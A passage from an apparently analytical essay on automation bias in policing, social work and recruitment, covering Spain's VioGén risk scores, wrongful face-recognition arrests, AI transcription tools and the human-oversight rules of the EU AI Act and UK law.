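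According to The New York Times, a police report noted that Hemid was tired and wanted to end the interview. Her neighbours had heard her scream, and staff at her children's school had seen signs of trouble, but they said the police had not interviewed them. An officer who relied only on Hemid's account could have made the same mistake without software. Nobody has established that the officer asked fewer questions because the software would assess the risk, so the case can't be confirmed as an example of automation bias.

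The score then influenced people who had not met the victim. Hemid's brother-in-law asked her lawyer for help when her husband ignored a restraining order, and says he was told that the police would do nothing because the score was low. In 2016 a judge refused a restraining order to Stefany González Escarraman, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and her family won a verdict against the state in 2020. Judges are supposed to check the police assessment, but they cannot do so independently if they rely on the score it produced.

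### Data that could reveal automation bias

In this invented example, officers at each of two police stations see 1,000 low scores. Independent reviewers later read everything available to the officers and decide that 60 of the scores at each station were too low.

| | Station A | Station B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores kept | 950 | 950 |
| Scores raised | 50 | 50 |
| Raised scores that were too low | 45 | 5 |
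| Scores that were too low and stayed that way | 15 | 55 |

Officers at both stations keep 95% of the scores, but those at station A catch three-quarters of the errors and those at station B catch almost none. Station B would be a good place to look for automation bias, though researchers would still need to find out whether its officers had neglected the evidence or had seen it but were short of patrols.

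Reviewers are needed because later attacks are a poor guide to which overrides were correct. If an officer raises a risk score and the extra patrols keep the man away from the woman, she comes to no harm and the override looks unnecessary. The reviewers should also not know which risk level the officer chose, because they may judge it too leniently if they do.

A cheaper method would be to have officers write down their own estimate before the software displays its level. Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI influences decisions, recommends this order as a better way of working. It would also create a record of how often officers lower their estimates after seeing a lower score.

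### VioGén since 2024

Police began using a new version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025), and the new protocol took effect in mid-2025. The form has new indicators, the ministry has recalibrated the formula, and the system draws on more databases. It does not use machine learning. Under the protocol, officers must also check the woman's account against other sources, such as witnesses and relatives, and leave as few answers as possible marked "unknown". They have up to 72 hours to finalise the first assessment. Officers following these rules might have spoken to Hemid's neighbours.

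The most visible change is the removal of the "negligible" risk level. The ministry says the name conflicted with the serious attacks that some women at this level later suffered. In the old system, as Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues describe it, police reassessed negligible cases within 90 days and low ones within 60. Police now have up to 90 days to reassess a low-risk woman without a court order, so some women have a higher risk label but the same maximum wait, and others may wait longer than before.

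Officers still see the level before they decide whether to raise it. The final decision is theirs under the protocol, but it already was when the 95% figure first appeared.

### Wrongful arrests after a face match

Face recognition software compares a photograph, often from a security camera, with a large collection of pictures and returns the most similar faces. Under most police policies, the result is a lead that officers have to confirm by other means.

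Police in the United States are publicly known to have wrongly arrested at least 15 people after a face match. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, list 14 cases for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against police use of face recognition and has represented some of the people arrested. A fifteenth person, Alain Vizcay Osorio, is not on their list. Police in Kentucky arrested him in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives a lower count of at least nine as of March 2026.

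We know about these cases because somebody discovered that something had gone wrong. When a detective looks into a match and discards it, there is no arrest to report, and no one would hear about an innocent person who pleaded guilty to get out of jail. The cases show how checking fails, but we can't turn 15 arrests into an error rate without knowing how many searches police run and what they do with the results.

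Officers sometimes ignore plain differences between the suspect and the person matched. Yu and Wessler point out that Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her and that Trevis Williams, in New York, was eight inches taller than the suspect. Their check can also depend on the match. In at least seven cases, police put the matched person's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a witness. The software had picked that face because it resembled the suspect's, and the other faces in the line-up resembled the suspect's less, so the witness was likely to choose it whether or not the person was guilty. The detective could then mistake the witness's choice for evidence independent of the match.

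### The arrest of Angela Lipps

The case of Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, is unusually well documented because the police chief in Fargo, North Dakota, admitted mistakes and Lipps later sued. The account below combines police statements with her complaint, as reported in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) and elsewhere.

1. A woman used a fake military identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts in the Fargo area, and security cameras filmed her.
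2. Police in the neighbouring city of West Fargo, who were investigating a similar case, ran a fake card through Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs from the internet. It pointed to a social media picture of Lipps.
3. A Fargo detective took up the lead. According to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*, he wrote in court documents that Lipps seemed to match the suspect's face, build and hairstyle.
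4. Nobody from the Fargo police contacted Lipps. She had never been to North Dakota.
5. County prosecutors applied for a warrant, and a judge agreed that there was probable cause.
6. Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She spent more than five months in custody, partly because of an unrelated probation matter in Tennessee and partly because she could not pay a $100,000 bond.
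7. Lipps and her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve.

Better software would not have fixed a weakness in the second step. The photograph on a fake card may not show the person carrying it, so even a perfect match would have identified only the face on the card. The camera footage showed the woman who took the money. KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy* reports the chief's statement that other people came to police attention when officers later submitted the surveillance photographs for analysis.

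The detective's check was weak because he compared Lipps with the suspect after software had already selected her for her looks. Her complaint maintains that the two women differed in build, features and tattoos. The bank records that led to her release would have been a much better check because they did not depend on her appearance. Asking for them, or phoning her, would have taken little time compared with extraditing her across the country.

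It is also unclear how much of this was deference to a computer. KFGO (2026) reported that the chief blamed "a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight". Fargo's commanders did not know that West Fargo had bought the software, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. FindLaw notes that prosecutors and a judge also accepted the case against Lipps. Each of them could assume that someone earlier had checked it, and social loafing works the same way without a computer. In December, Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026) reported that Fargo denies the allegations in the lawsuit and has asked the court to dismiss it.

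Police can also receive a face match without being told that it came from software. Yu and Wessler describe a Maryland case in which a bank investigator emailed a suspect's picture to a list of police and private investigators. Someone ran it through face recognition and replied with the name of Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. Williams spent six months in jail. A detective trained to distrust face matches would have had no reason to think that the identification was one.

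Fargo's new rules would have stopped the use of West Fargo's match. According to Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), they restrict who may request a search, require a commander's approval, allow only state or federal bodies to run the search, and require a record of each request. None of these rules covers what a detective must do after a match comes back. Detroit's rules, which resulted from a lawsuit over an earlier arrest, do cover that stage and now bar officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up.

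In Osorio's case, a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The ruling lets Osorio's lawsuit go ahead but does not settle what the detective did. The complaint says the department already had a policy against treating a match as proof of identity, which would mean the problem was not the lack of a rule.

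### Officers who question their scores

Fieldwork inside police forces gives a different picture from the arrests, partly because researchers also see routine work in which nothing goes wrong. For *Algorithmic policing*, Marciniak (2022) interviewed seven officers of a medium-sized English force that ranks everyone in its database of suspects and offenders. The score multiplies a person's estimated risk of reoffending by the harm of their past offences, where a murder counts 100 and a burglary 40. Budget cuts had led the force to look for a way to decide whom to deal with first.

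The officers filtered the list by area, age or type of offence rather than simply starting at the top, and looked up the files of people they did not recognise. A chief inspector read one woman's file and found that she was ranked among the most wanted because police had arrested her, along with more than 20 others, in a murder inquiry. They had never charged her, and the inspector's team took her off the list. The developers had meant the score to count only convictions and cases still before the courts, so she probably should not have been on the list.

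A high score also led police to reassess a threat between two brothers. Officers had treated it as a minor domestic incident, but when a colleague looked again, one brother's history suggested that he might really stab the other. The force then put stronger safeguards in place.

These officers used their discretion but did not feel free to disregard the score. The chief inspector feared that something terrible would happen and someone would ask about the warning on the screen: "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" In meetings, officers had to be able to explain why they had passed over a high-scoring person. Nobody is likely to ask why an officer followed a score, so the pressure is only towards following it. Besides making people check more carefully, this pressure could make them act on scores they do not believe. That would look like automation bias in the records but would come from fear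 of blame.

These interviews can't show how common careful checking is, because a manager introduced Marciniak to "power users" who were keen on the system and were describing their own conduct. They had helped the developers or ranked among the heaviest users in the software's records. Even they knew only roughly how it calculated the scores, although the same platform provided an explanation. They relied on whether a score seemed plausible when compared with the file.

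### Indifference and resentment

Other forces have bought predictive tools that staff hardly use. Marciniak cites research by Waardenburg and colleagues in which intelligence analysts largely stopped using a system's predictions, because police managers wanted to know why an area needed patrols and the software didn't show this. In the English force, by contrast, the need to justify decisions encouraged officers to use the algorithm, perhaps because they could trace a score to a file and so had something to tell their managers.

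In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin (2020) drew on fieldwork in a large American police department and a criminal court. Staff in both feared that predictive tools would devalue their skills and let managers watch them more closely. They responded by dragging their feet and obscuring the data the tools depended on. Brayne and Christin conclude that the tools moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation instead of removing it.

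Some patrol software directs officers to locations and also records where they go, so the fear of being tracked is reasonable. An officer who ignores such software may object to the tracking rather than the predictions. This reaction is closer to the powerlessness described in theories of alienation than to algorithm aversion, and more accurate predictions would not remove it.

Officers can also use their discretion when they fill in the questionnaire. Marciniak cites studies from Britain and Canada in which some staff who supervised offenders chose answers that would make the score match their own judgment. A Spanish officer could do the same by marking a doubtful indicator as present. The record would then show that the officer had kept the automatic score, even though the officer had chosen the answers to produce it. If this is common, the 95% figure overstates how far Spanish police defer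 to VioGén.

### Reports drafted by AI

Some American police departments have also begun to use software that turns body-camera audio into a draft report, which the officer edits and signs. The software is marketed mainly as a way to save time. Adams and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *No Man's Hand*, a randomised trial covering 755 reports by 85 patrol officers in a medium-sized department, and found that the software made no significant difference to how long the reports took.

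This could have improved accuracy if officers used the time they saved on typing to check the draft, but they may equally have used it to rearrange sentences. The trial measured time, not mistakes, so its results don't show which they did. A test of automation bias would compare the drafts with the recordings and count the errors that remained when the officer signed.

As with other summaries, omissions would probably be the hardest errors to catch. A draft based on sound would leave out, for example, a man silently reaching for his pocket. Officers are also witnesses to what they describe, and one who reads a fluent account of an arrest before writing their own may no longer be sure which details they remember. A recruiter who doubts a summary can go back to the application. An officer can check the video, which can settle some doubts but can't show what the officer believed when deciding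 to use force.

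## What professionals say about control, skill and meaning

An officer's signature on an AI-drafted report shows that the officer accepted the text, but not how closely they read it or whether they still consider the work their own. Interviews give better evidence on both points. Researchers have asked social workers, welfare caseworkers and recruiters how they use algorithmic advice, how it has affected their skills, and whether it has made their jobs better or worse. Their answers depend heavily on what the technology does and who decided to introduce it.

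### Alienation in Danish welfare offices

*Meaninglessness and Powerlessness* (2020) applies the idea of alienation most directly. It draws on interviews with 13 Danish welfare professionals about the digitalisation of their work. They described meaninglessness from a lack of human connection, and powerlessness in the form of "forced ignorance". Both affected their job satisfaction and how they assessed citizens' cases.

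These labels don't fit Seeman's definitions well. Seeman used "meaninglessness" to mean not understanding the events one takes part in, which sounds more like forced ignorance. Losing contact with clients is closer to Marx's estrangement from other people. A researcher who compared these interviews with scores on a questionnaire about meaninglessness could therefore be comparing two different complaints.

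Digitalisation also covers much more than algorithmic advice. In Denmark, self-service has been one of its key instruments, according to *The reorganization of the bureaucratic encounter in a digitized public administration*. When an unemployed man fills in an online form instead of meeting a caseworker, the caseworker loses contact with him even if no algorithm gives advice. Forced ignorance could have more to do with algorithms, since a caseworker may be unable to find out how a system reached its result, but a locked database could have the same effect. The study links alienation to digital work as a whole, so it can't show how much a risk score would add to it.

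Similar feelings arise without new technology. Tammelin analysed interviews with Finnish social workers about a non-algorithmic reform proposed between 2015 and 2019 and found that feelings of powerlessness and meaninglessness were common.

Not all Danish social workers are as gloomy as those in the 13 interviews. A survey described in Aarhus University's *New report* found them divided over digital systems. In *Mastering the alienating forces of street level bureaucracy*, Karmsteen studied Danish child welfare workers who found meaning in administrative work, partly through solidarity with colleagues. They saw paperwork as closely connected to helping families.

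### Tools as a second opinion

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 children's services practitioners about algorithmic advice. They worked at four sites in Britain and the United States, where agencies had introduced or were preparing to introduce one of three tools. Nine said they would reconsider or change a decision because of the tool, but not always. Snow calls this combination of advice and judgment "artificing". Ignoring the tool was less common, and deferring to it was rare.

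The nine used the advice in different ways. Some used it to decide which cases to look at first, and one treated the tool like an experienced colleague. Another said they would go back through a case they had decided to close if it scored 20. A social worker with long experience thought such tools guarded against the high tolerance for neglect that people in the job develop. For these practitioners, the advice supported their own judgment.

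Two of the four sites were not yet using their tool in everyday work, so practitioners there could only say what they expected to do. Snow also classified people by their own accounts, and those accounts may be no more reliable than the accounts of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine. The recorded meetings in Douglas County are better evidence that child protection staff rarely defer to the algorithm, because researchers could hear the discussions.

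Combining advice with judgment does not guarantee a better decision. Snow gave practitioners a fictional case of a boy whom the tool rated as low-risk apart from his poor school attendance. They also read that staff had wrongly closed an almost identical case a week earlier, when the child was being abused. Several said this would make them more cautious, which Snow interprets as recall bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a memorable event. By this and similar standards, seven of the nine practitioners showed some bias.

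That judgment seems harsh, because a recent mistake in a nearly identical case is a fairly good reason to look again. Snow concedes that some practitioners may have been updating their beliefs rationally. Others distrusted the low rating because they associated poor attendance with domestic abuse. Snow calls this focus irrational, but it could equally be expertise, and only the outcomes of real cases could show which it was.

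### A score that helps a caseworker argue

Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, asked Danish caseworkers when they would want help from AI. About 35 caseworkers from different public services took part in a workshop in 2019, and the researchers later interviewed five who helped unemployed people find work. The caseworkers saw value in AI that would strengthen their position when asking managers for extra resources for a case or assigning an unemployed person to a job programme.

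Suppose a caseworker has asked a manager three times for money to have a client's back pain assessed. The caseworker might finally persuade the manager by citing a score that marks the client as likely to remain unemployed for years. The caseworker would then have more influence, which is the opposite of powerlessness. But the client may also find it harder to object to a programme when the caseworker can cite a score, so some of the caseworker's new power would come at the client's expense.

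These were mostly hopes about what AI could do. Denmark's labour market agency had already built a tool that predicted long-term unemployment, but caseworkers struggled to understand its predictions and were unsure how useful they were. Flügge and colleagues also warn that designers tend to picture a caseworker working alone at a screen. In practice, caseworkers depend on documents from colleagues and doctors and negotiate over what those documents mean. A tool that ignored this could leave caseworkers more isolated, even if they found its advice useful.

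### Social workers who no longer take notes

British social workers interviewed about earlier uses of AI reported largely negative experiences, and the interviews showed a gap between what organisations wanted from AI and what practitioners thought of it. AI transcription tools, which turn a recorded conversation into a transcript, a summary or a draft of an official document, have had a much warmer reception.

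Their appeal is easy to understand. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025) cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked 45 hours a week on average. They spent 29 of those hours on a computer or doing paperwork and only 11 with children, young people, parents and carers. In an October 2024 poll described by Stephenson and Samuel (2025), in *AI in social work*, 21% of 713 social workers had used AI for everyday tasks. By 2025, 85 local authorities were using a single transcription tool, according to Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*

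Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body that published a study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with managers and technical experts. The social workers were overwhelmingly enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved only an occasional two or three minutes.

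The effect on some social workers' lives was large. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who no longer turned on a laptop at weekends or late at night. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar held by the Scottish children's care centre CELCIS, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described a social worker who now had time to ask children how their day at school had been. Before, she had managed little beyond the legally required contact.

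Social workers also said they felt more present in meetings because they did not have to look at a laptop or take notes. In the Danish interviews, digitalisation was associated with a loss of human connection, but the transcription tool seems to have restored some of it. This is probably because the tool removes the typing that interrupts a conversation, whereas self-service replaces the conversation itself.

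Some interviewees, however, worried that the tools removed their professional judgment and their voice. They found the generated text formal, academic and less centred on the person. One social worker, who preferred to gather information through casual chat, did not think a transcript would be useful. Others pointed out that recording can distress people who have had bad experiences such as police interviews.

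### Mistakes in the record

One tool recorded that a client had suicidal thoughts when the client had never mentioned suicide. The social worker noticed the error, but other mistakes reached official files. One interviewee had seen a child's record that contained wrong names or irrelevant talk about a cat because a colleague had not proofread it properly. Such a lapse could reflect automation bias, but a social worker may also skip proofreading because they are rushed, even if they don't trust the tool much.

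Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, compares the tool his staff use to a Dictaphone with a built-in typist. The comparison works best for a plain transcript, because a summary also involves choosing what matters, and modern tools can add things that nobody said. *Developing an LLM-based documentation support system with care workers* (Koeszegi, 2026) reports on a prototype tested in Austrian nursing homes, including on 40 recordings of real care. Every summary contained useful information, but the summaries also included inaccurate or irrelevant content.

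Checking can take up much of the time that a tool saves. According to Parker, some social workers spent a few minutes reviewing the text and others spent hours. Checking may also become impossible later, because some tools delete the original audio within 30 days, the legal charity JUSTICE warns (Hilborne, 2026, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*). If a mother tells a family court months later that she never said what is in the record, the court can't listen to the conversation. The social worker may remember it, but may also have read the incorrect summary several times by then.

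None of this shows that AI records are worse than the ones they replace. Overworked people forget things and write notes late, and some interviewees said the tools captured details they would have missed. Parker accepts that AI records, used responsibly, may be at least as good as a stretched social worker's own notes. Researchers could test this by recording visits, having some social workers write their own notes and others edit AI drafts for the same visits, and counting the errors and omissions in both.

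### Who gets the saved time

Whether transcription makes the job more meaningful also depends on what social workers do with the hours they save. Most of the social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed decided this for themselves. But managers spoke of pressure to show a return on the investment, and one wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker said team discussions were more often about time saved than quality.

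Morgan says the tool was never meant to cut costs and that social workers already had too much to do. Before it arrived, a review found that frontline children and family staff in Dumfries and Galloway worked nine hours a week beyond their paid hours. In a trial, staff in an adult protection team saved up to nine hours a week on administration. The council trained 1,100 people but did not make them use the tool, and about 300 became regular users.

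This account is encouraging, but it comes from the director who chose the tool. The trial team also had many vacancies, so Morgan had a particular reason to want a quick result there. By the time of the webinar, the council had not yet repeated its review of how staff spent their time.

Other employers have different plans. In November 2026, Eichler's *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* reported that an AI tool could help replace more than 20 jobs that Worcestershire County Council was cutting. Three days later, the government published guidance on AI. The Department of Health and Social Care's announcement, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), promised something closer to Morgan's version.

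The employer may matter more here than the software, as Marx's view of machinery would suggest. Two social workers could find the same tool equally accurate, but one might spend the saved hours with families while the other might get a larger caseload. A survey that asked only whether they liked the tool could easily miss this difference, especially if the larger caseload came a year later.

### Recruiters and decisions made in advance

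Recruiters use generated text for more than keeping records. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people in the United States who had used generative AI in hiring (*Resume-ing Control*, 2026). Nearly all felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. One director said that the company didn't use AI for any "real decisions in hiring".

Yet this director's team used AI at almost every earlier stage. The AI transcribed a conversation with the manager who wanted to fill the post, picked out themes, and used them to produce interview questions and a rubric for scoring applicants. The director said the team had to do little more to the results. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it can shape a decision before anyone realises they are making one.

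In an invented example, a manager wants to hire someone who knows the product and gets on with clients. The AI drafts a rubric that also includes experience of managing large teams, and nobody removes that criterion. The recruiter then gives two applicants scores out of ten.

| Criterion | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product | 7 | 7 |
| Work with clients | 9 | 6 |
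| Total on the manager's criteria | 16 | 13 |
| Managing large teams (added by the AI) | 3 | 8 |
| Total on the full rubric | 19 | 21 |

The recruiter reads both applications carefully, scores them fairly and chooses B. The AI made no recommendation about either applicant, so an employer that monitored overrides would find nothing wrong. The recruiter could truthfully say that a human made the decision, even though the unneeded criterion determined the outcome.

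Similarly, an AI-written rubric used by the director's team contained an item, around seventh on the list, that should not have been there. The recruiters did not notice it until they had to rank candidates. They made this commission error when they accepted the rubric, not when they judged the applicants.

Summaries can influence decisions in a similar way. One recruiter had AI summarise candidates' answers and put the summary in the file for the hiring manager. People very rarely looked at the recording or full transcript. If the summary left out a candidate's best answer, the manager would make an omission error without doing anything unusual.

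Surati and colleagues make a convincing case that AI could have shaped decisions, but they did not measure how often it changed one. They also had no comparison group. Recruiters without AI take some of their criteria from old job advertisements and personnel department templates, and a bad template can have the same hidden influence for years. AI may be worse than a template because it produces a new and plausible rubric for each job, or better because it starts from what the manager said.

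### Feeling in control of a bot

One recruiter still felt in control even though she moved the 15% of applicants approved by an AI agent on to interviews "almost blindly". She said that she was responsible for the result and that the bot would do only what she told it. Her feeling is understandable, since people in the ghost experiment also felt they had caused a movement when they had told the computer which way to go. But "left" is a much more precise instruction than "find good applicants", and the recruiter never saw which applicants the bot had wrongly rejected.

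The interviews, in which recruiters claimed final authority, may be consistent with the experiments in which military cadets felt less responsible when they had AI advice. Even with that advice, the cadets' average rating of their responsibility was well above the middle of the scale. Someone who gave such a rating might well say in an interview that the decision was theirs. Recruiters could likewise have lost some of their sense of control and still claim final authority. Several also had a reason to claim it, since they believed that AI should not make hiring decisions.

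### Pressure to use AI

Recruiters had less control over whether to use AI. One recruiter's company was about to make using AI to increase productivity an annual goal for every department, and another said their company was asking staff to use it. One director thought companies without AI would not survive, and other recruiters worried about falling behind colleagues who filled posts faster.

Staff as well as managers pushed for AI. One chief executive described a colleague who kept asking when the company's ChatGPT account would be ready and insisted that the team needed it, though the executive was not sure that it did. In the terms of the Dutch midwife survey, the recruiters who received orders to use AI had little influence over the policy, but many of them thought it made sense.

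Applicants added to the pressure on recruiters, who believed that AI had made applying so easy that people no longer considered whether they were suitable. Some recruiters used AI filters to cope with the volume of applications. Recruiters also began to distrust applications that matched a job too well, and one treated bold type in a résumé as a warning sign. This suspicion could harm an honest applicant who fits the job perfectly, even if no algorithm ranks them.

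Because they trusted written applications less, several recruiters relied more on instinct and on whether a candidate would fit the company's culture. They saw this as the part of the job that AI could not do. It may have helped them feel that the work was still theirs, but Surati and colleagues warn that it can bring back old prejudices. One recruiter had mixed feelings for this reason. In another case, AI seems to have reduced a prejudice. The chief executive had not wanted to hire a woman someone on the team already knew, but reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well on a test.

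### Small gains, according to a few people

Surati and colleagues conclude that AI brought recruiters only marginal gains, although one recruiter claimed that it could save 60% of the working day and another said it helped massively. Others complained that writing a sufficiently detailed prompt took longer than doing the task, or that they had to spend time checking whether applicants were real.

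These accounts can all be true, because a tool may save time on notes without helping anyone find better employees. But the evidence that AI doesn't help find better employees is thin. Most of the quotations about disappointing results come from one recruiter, who had not seen any company's placements rise sharply. The recruiter also blamed higher staff turnover on applicants who used too much AI. Placement and turnover records from before and after a company adopted AI would be much better evidence.

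### Wary rather than averse

*Exploring the Duality of Perceptions* (Tandon, Dhir and colleagues, 2024) found similarly mixed views in written answers from a larger group of 58 HR professionals in Britain and the United States, most of them managers. They were uncertain about algorithms and worried about harm to their organisations, but also appreciated the benefits. Some coped with their fears by avoiding the technology, while others embraced it or tried to work with it. Tandon and colleagues think "wariness" describes most of them better than "aversion".

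This aversion differs from the kind that Dietvorst and colleagues measured. Their participants lost accuracy by rejecting a better forecast, whereas the HR professionals described feelings, which may have been justified. The questions asked whether people had encountered fear or aversion and how they dealt with it, so unsurprisingly many wrote about fear. Because the answers were written, the researchers could not ask about vague ones as an interviewer would.

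*Artificial Intelligence and Professionals' Work Alienation* (Houssaini, 2025), a bachelor's thesis based on seven interviews with professionals from various fields, found a sharper split. Some said AI had reduced their autonomy and left them emotionally detached, while others felt more connected to their work. The sample is too small and varied to explain the split, but the results suggest that averaging such answers would hide it.

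### Reported and measured loss of skill

Several of the 22 recruiters thought they were losing skills or failing to acquire them. One, a year into the job, was trying to depend less on ChatGPT because they feared being unable to work without it. Another used AI to write screening questions about unfamiliar technologies and compared this to reading from a prompter. But the same recruiter also asked AI to explain those technologies in plain language, and could talk to candidates more confidently as a result. A third learned from ChatGPT how to use Excel formulas and could now write one unaided.

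Surati and colleagues use "deskilling" broadly, to include reluctance to read long résumés, failure to check AI drafts, and uncertainty about which tasks to keep for oneself. All of these could lead to a loss of skill, but none proves that it has happened. A recruiter who hates reading résumés may still be good at it, and someone who has only ever worked with ChatGPT can't lose a skill they never had. Bainbridge worried that the generation after the manual operators would never acquire their skills. That may be the more serious problem here, since switching off the software can't restore a skill that workers never learned.

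To measure deskilling, researchers have to test people without the tool. The tumour detection study mentioned in the first section did this, but medicine is only an analogy for these professions. Researchers can count the tumours a clinician finds, but they have no agreed way to measure some of a social worker's skills, such as getting a frightened child to talk.

The closest measured evidence on note-taking comes from *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), which compared three versions of an AI note-taking tool. The most basic version gave users a transcript, while the most automated produced structured notes every minute or two. People engaged less with the material during the task when the AI did more, but this was not a lasting loss of ability.

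A social worker who writes up a visit has to decide what was important and how it fits with what they already know, and they may notice a contradiction while doing so. In workshops described by *Empowering Social Service with AI* (2025), practitioners wanted help with tedious jobs such as rewriting the same information for different agencies. They also found it hard to piece together an assessment from many pages of case notes. They would probably lose little skill if AI did the rewriting. Piecing together an assessment is hard because it requires judgment, so giving that task to AI could remove much of the practice through which they learn.

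AI could also improve social workers' skills. A social worker who spends less time typing gets more practice at talking to families, and senior staff in the workshops thought AI could help workers bring theory into their writing. An agency could test this by asking staff to assess a recorded family visit without AI, once before it introduces a tool and again a year later. It would need to compare them with a similar group that didn't have the tool, because people also improve with experience.

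### Who takes part, and what they remember

Small interview studies are good for identifying kinds of experience but poor for estimating how common each one is. If 10% of staff routinely accepted a tool's advice without reading the file, a random sample of 13 people would miss all of them about a quarter of the time, and a sample of 22 about a tenth of the time. Snow's finding that deference is rare is therefore compatible with a substantial minority who defer.

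The samples were not random either. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people through LinkedIn, and 19 took part. The other three came through acquaintances and referrals. Participants had to have used generative AI in a recent hiring job, so the study left out recruiters who had refused to try it. The Ada Lovelace Institute also spoke mainly to users. In Dumfries and Galloway, most staff trained to use the transcription tool had not become regular users, and hearing their reasons might have made the overall picture less enthusiastic.

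People's answers may also depend on how interviewers asked the questions. Surati and colleagues worded their questions about deskilling and the benefits of AI to make it feel normal to admit to either. This could have encouraged honesty, but it could also have led people to describe ordinary laziness as a loss of skill. Three participants withheld details because of company policy.

The researchers tried to reduce memory errors by asking recruiters to reconstruct their most recent hire. But people can't remember an influence they never noticed, so interviews alone can't show how much the AI contributed as an "invisible architect". Researchers could compare the AI's first draft of a rubric with the version the recruiter used, then ask the recruiter to justify each criterion that hadn't changed. A recruiter who could justify them would have made the rubric their own, even if the AI had written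 all of it.

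## Whether human review and other remedies work

Legislators in Europe and Britain have dealt with the risks of algorithmic advice largely by requiring a person who can check and reject it. The recruiters who told interviewers that they alone made the hiring decisions were describing what the law expects of them. This requirement protects a job applicant or a family only if the person responsible actually checks the advice.

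### What European law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools and many police tools. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
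- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override what it produces
- stop the system

Remote face recognition has a stricter rule, under which at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt the police if the requirement is considered disproportionate. A second check may add little if both people compare the same two photographs. A detective, prosecutors and a judge all let the case against Angela Lipps proceed.

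These rules do not apply yet. After an amendment to the Act, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing. For high-risk AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to make reviewers aware of it falls on developers, who control only some of its causes. Developers design the screen and write the instructions, but employers set the caseload and decide what happens to someone who makes a mistake. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires employers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but does not mention automation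 bias. A developer might therefore try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, while an agency gives the reviewer 40 cases a day. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts should read the Act as requiring both employers and developers to take measures that work.

A breach would be hard to prove. A single wrong decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine how long each decision took. Decision times would reveal a recruiter who approved 200 rankings in ten minutes, but not one who read every application and explained away whatever contradicted the ranking.

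### The British test

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is "solely" automated if there was no meaningful human involvement. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains this phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should look at the decision early enough to affect it, be able to influence the outcome, and have the authority to change it. They should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the information behind the decision. These conditions apply to every decision, so spot checks are not enough.

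A recruiter who opens the top 20 of 300 ranked applications would probably fail this test. No one reviewed the other 280, so software alone rejected them, even though a person chose whom to interview.

More than 30 employers volunteered to discuss their methods for the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Most had thought that their tools only supported decisions, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The ICO did not audit these employers, and volunteers may not be typical, but its findings are a reason to doubt recruiters' claims of complete control. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026), published on 31 March, called on businesses to review their use of such decisions.

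Failing the test does not by itself make a hiring process illegal. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that Britain used to ban solely automated decisions, with narrow exceptions, but has mostly allowed them with safeguards since February 2026. For example, employers must let applicants contest the result.

A decision that passes the test can still be unsound. In the previous section's invented example, the recruiter read both applications, had full authority and could explain every score, but a criterion the AI had added still determined who got the job.

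### Green's objection

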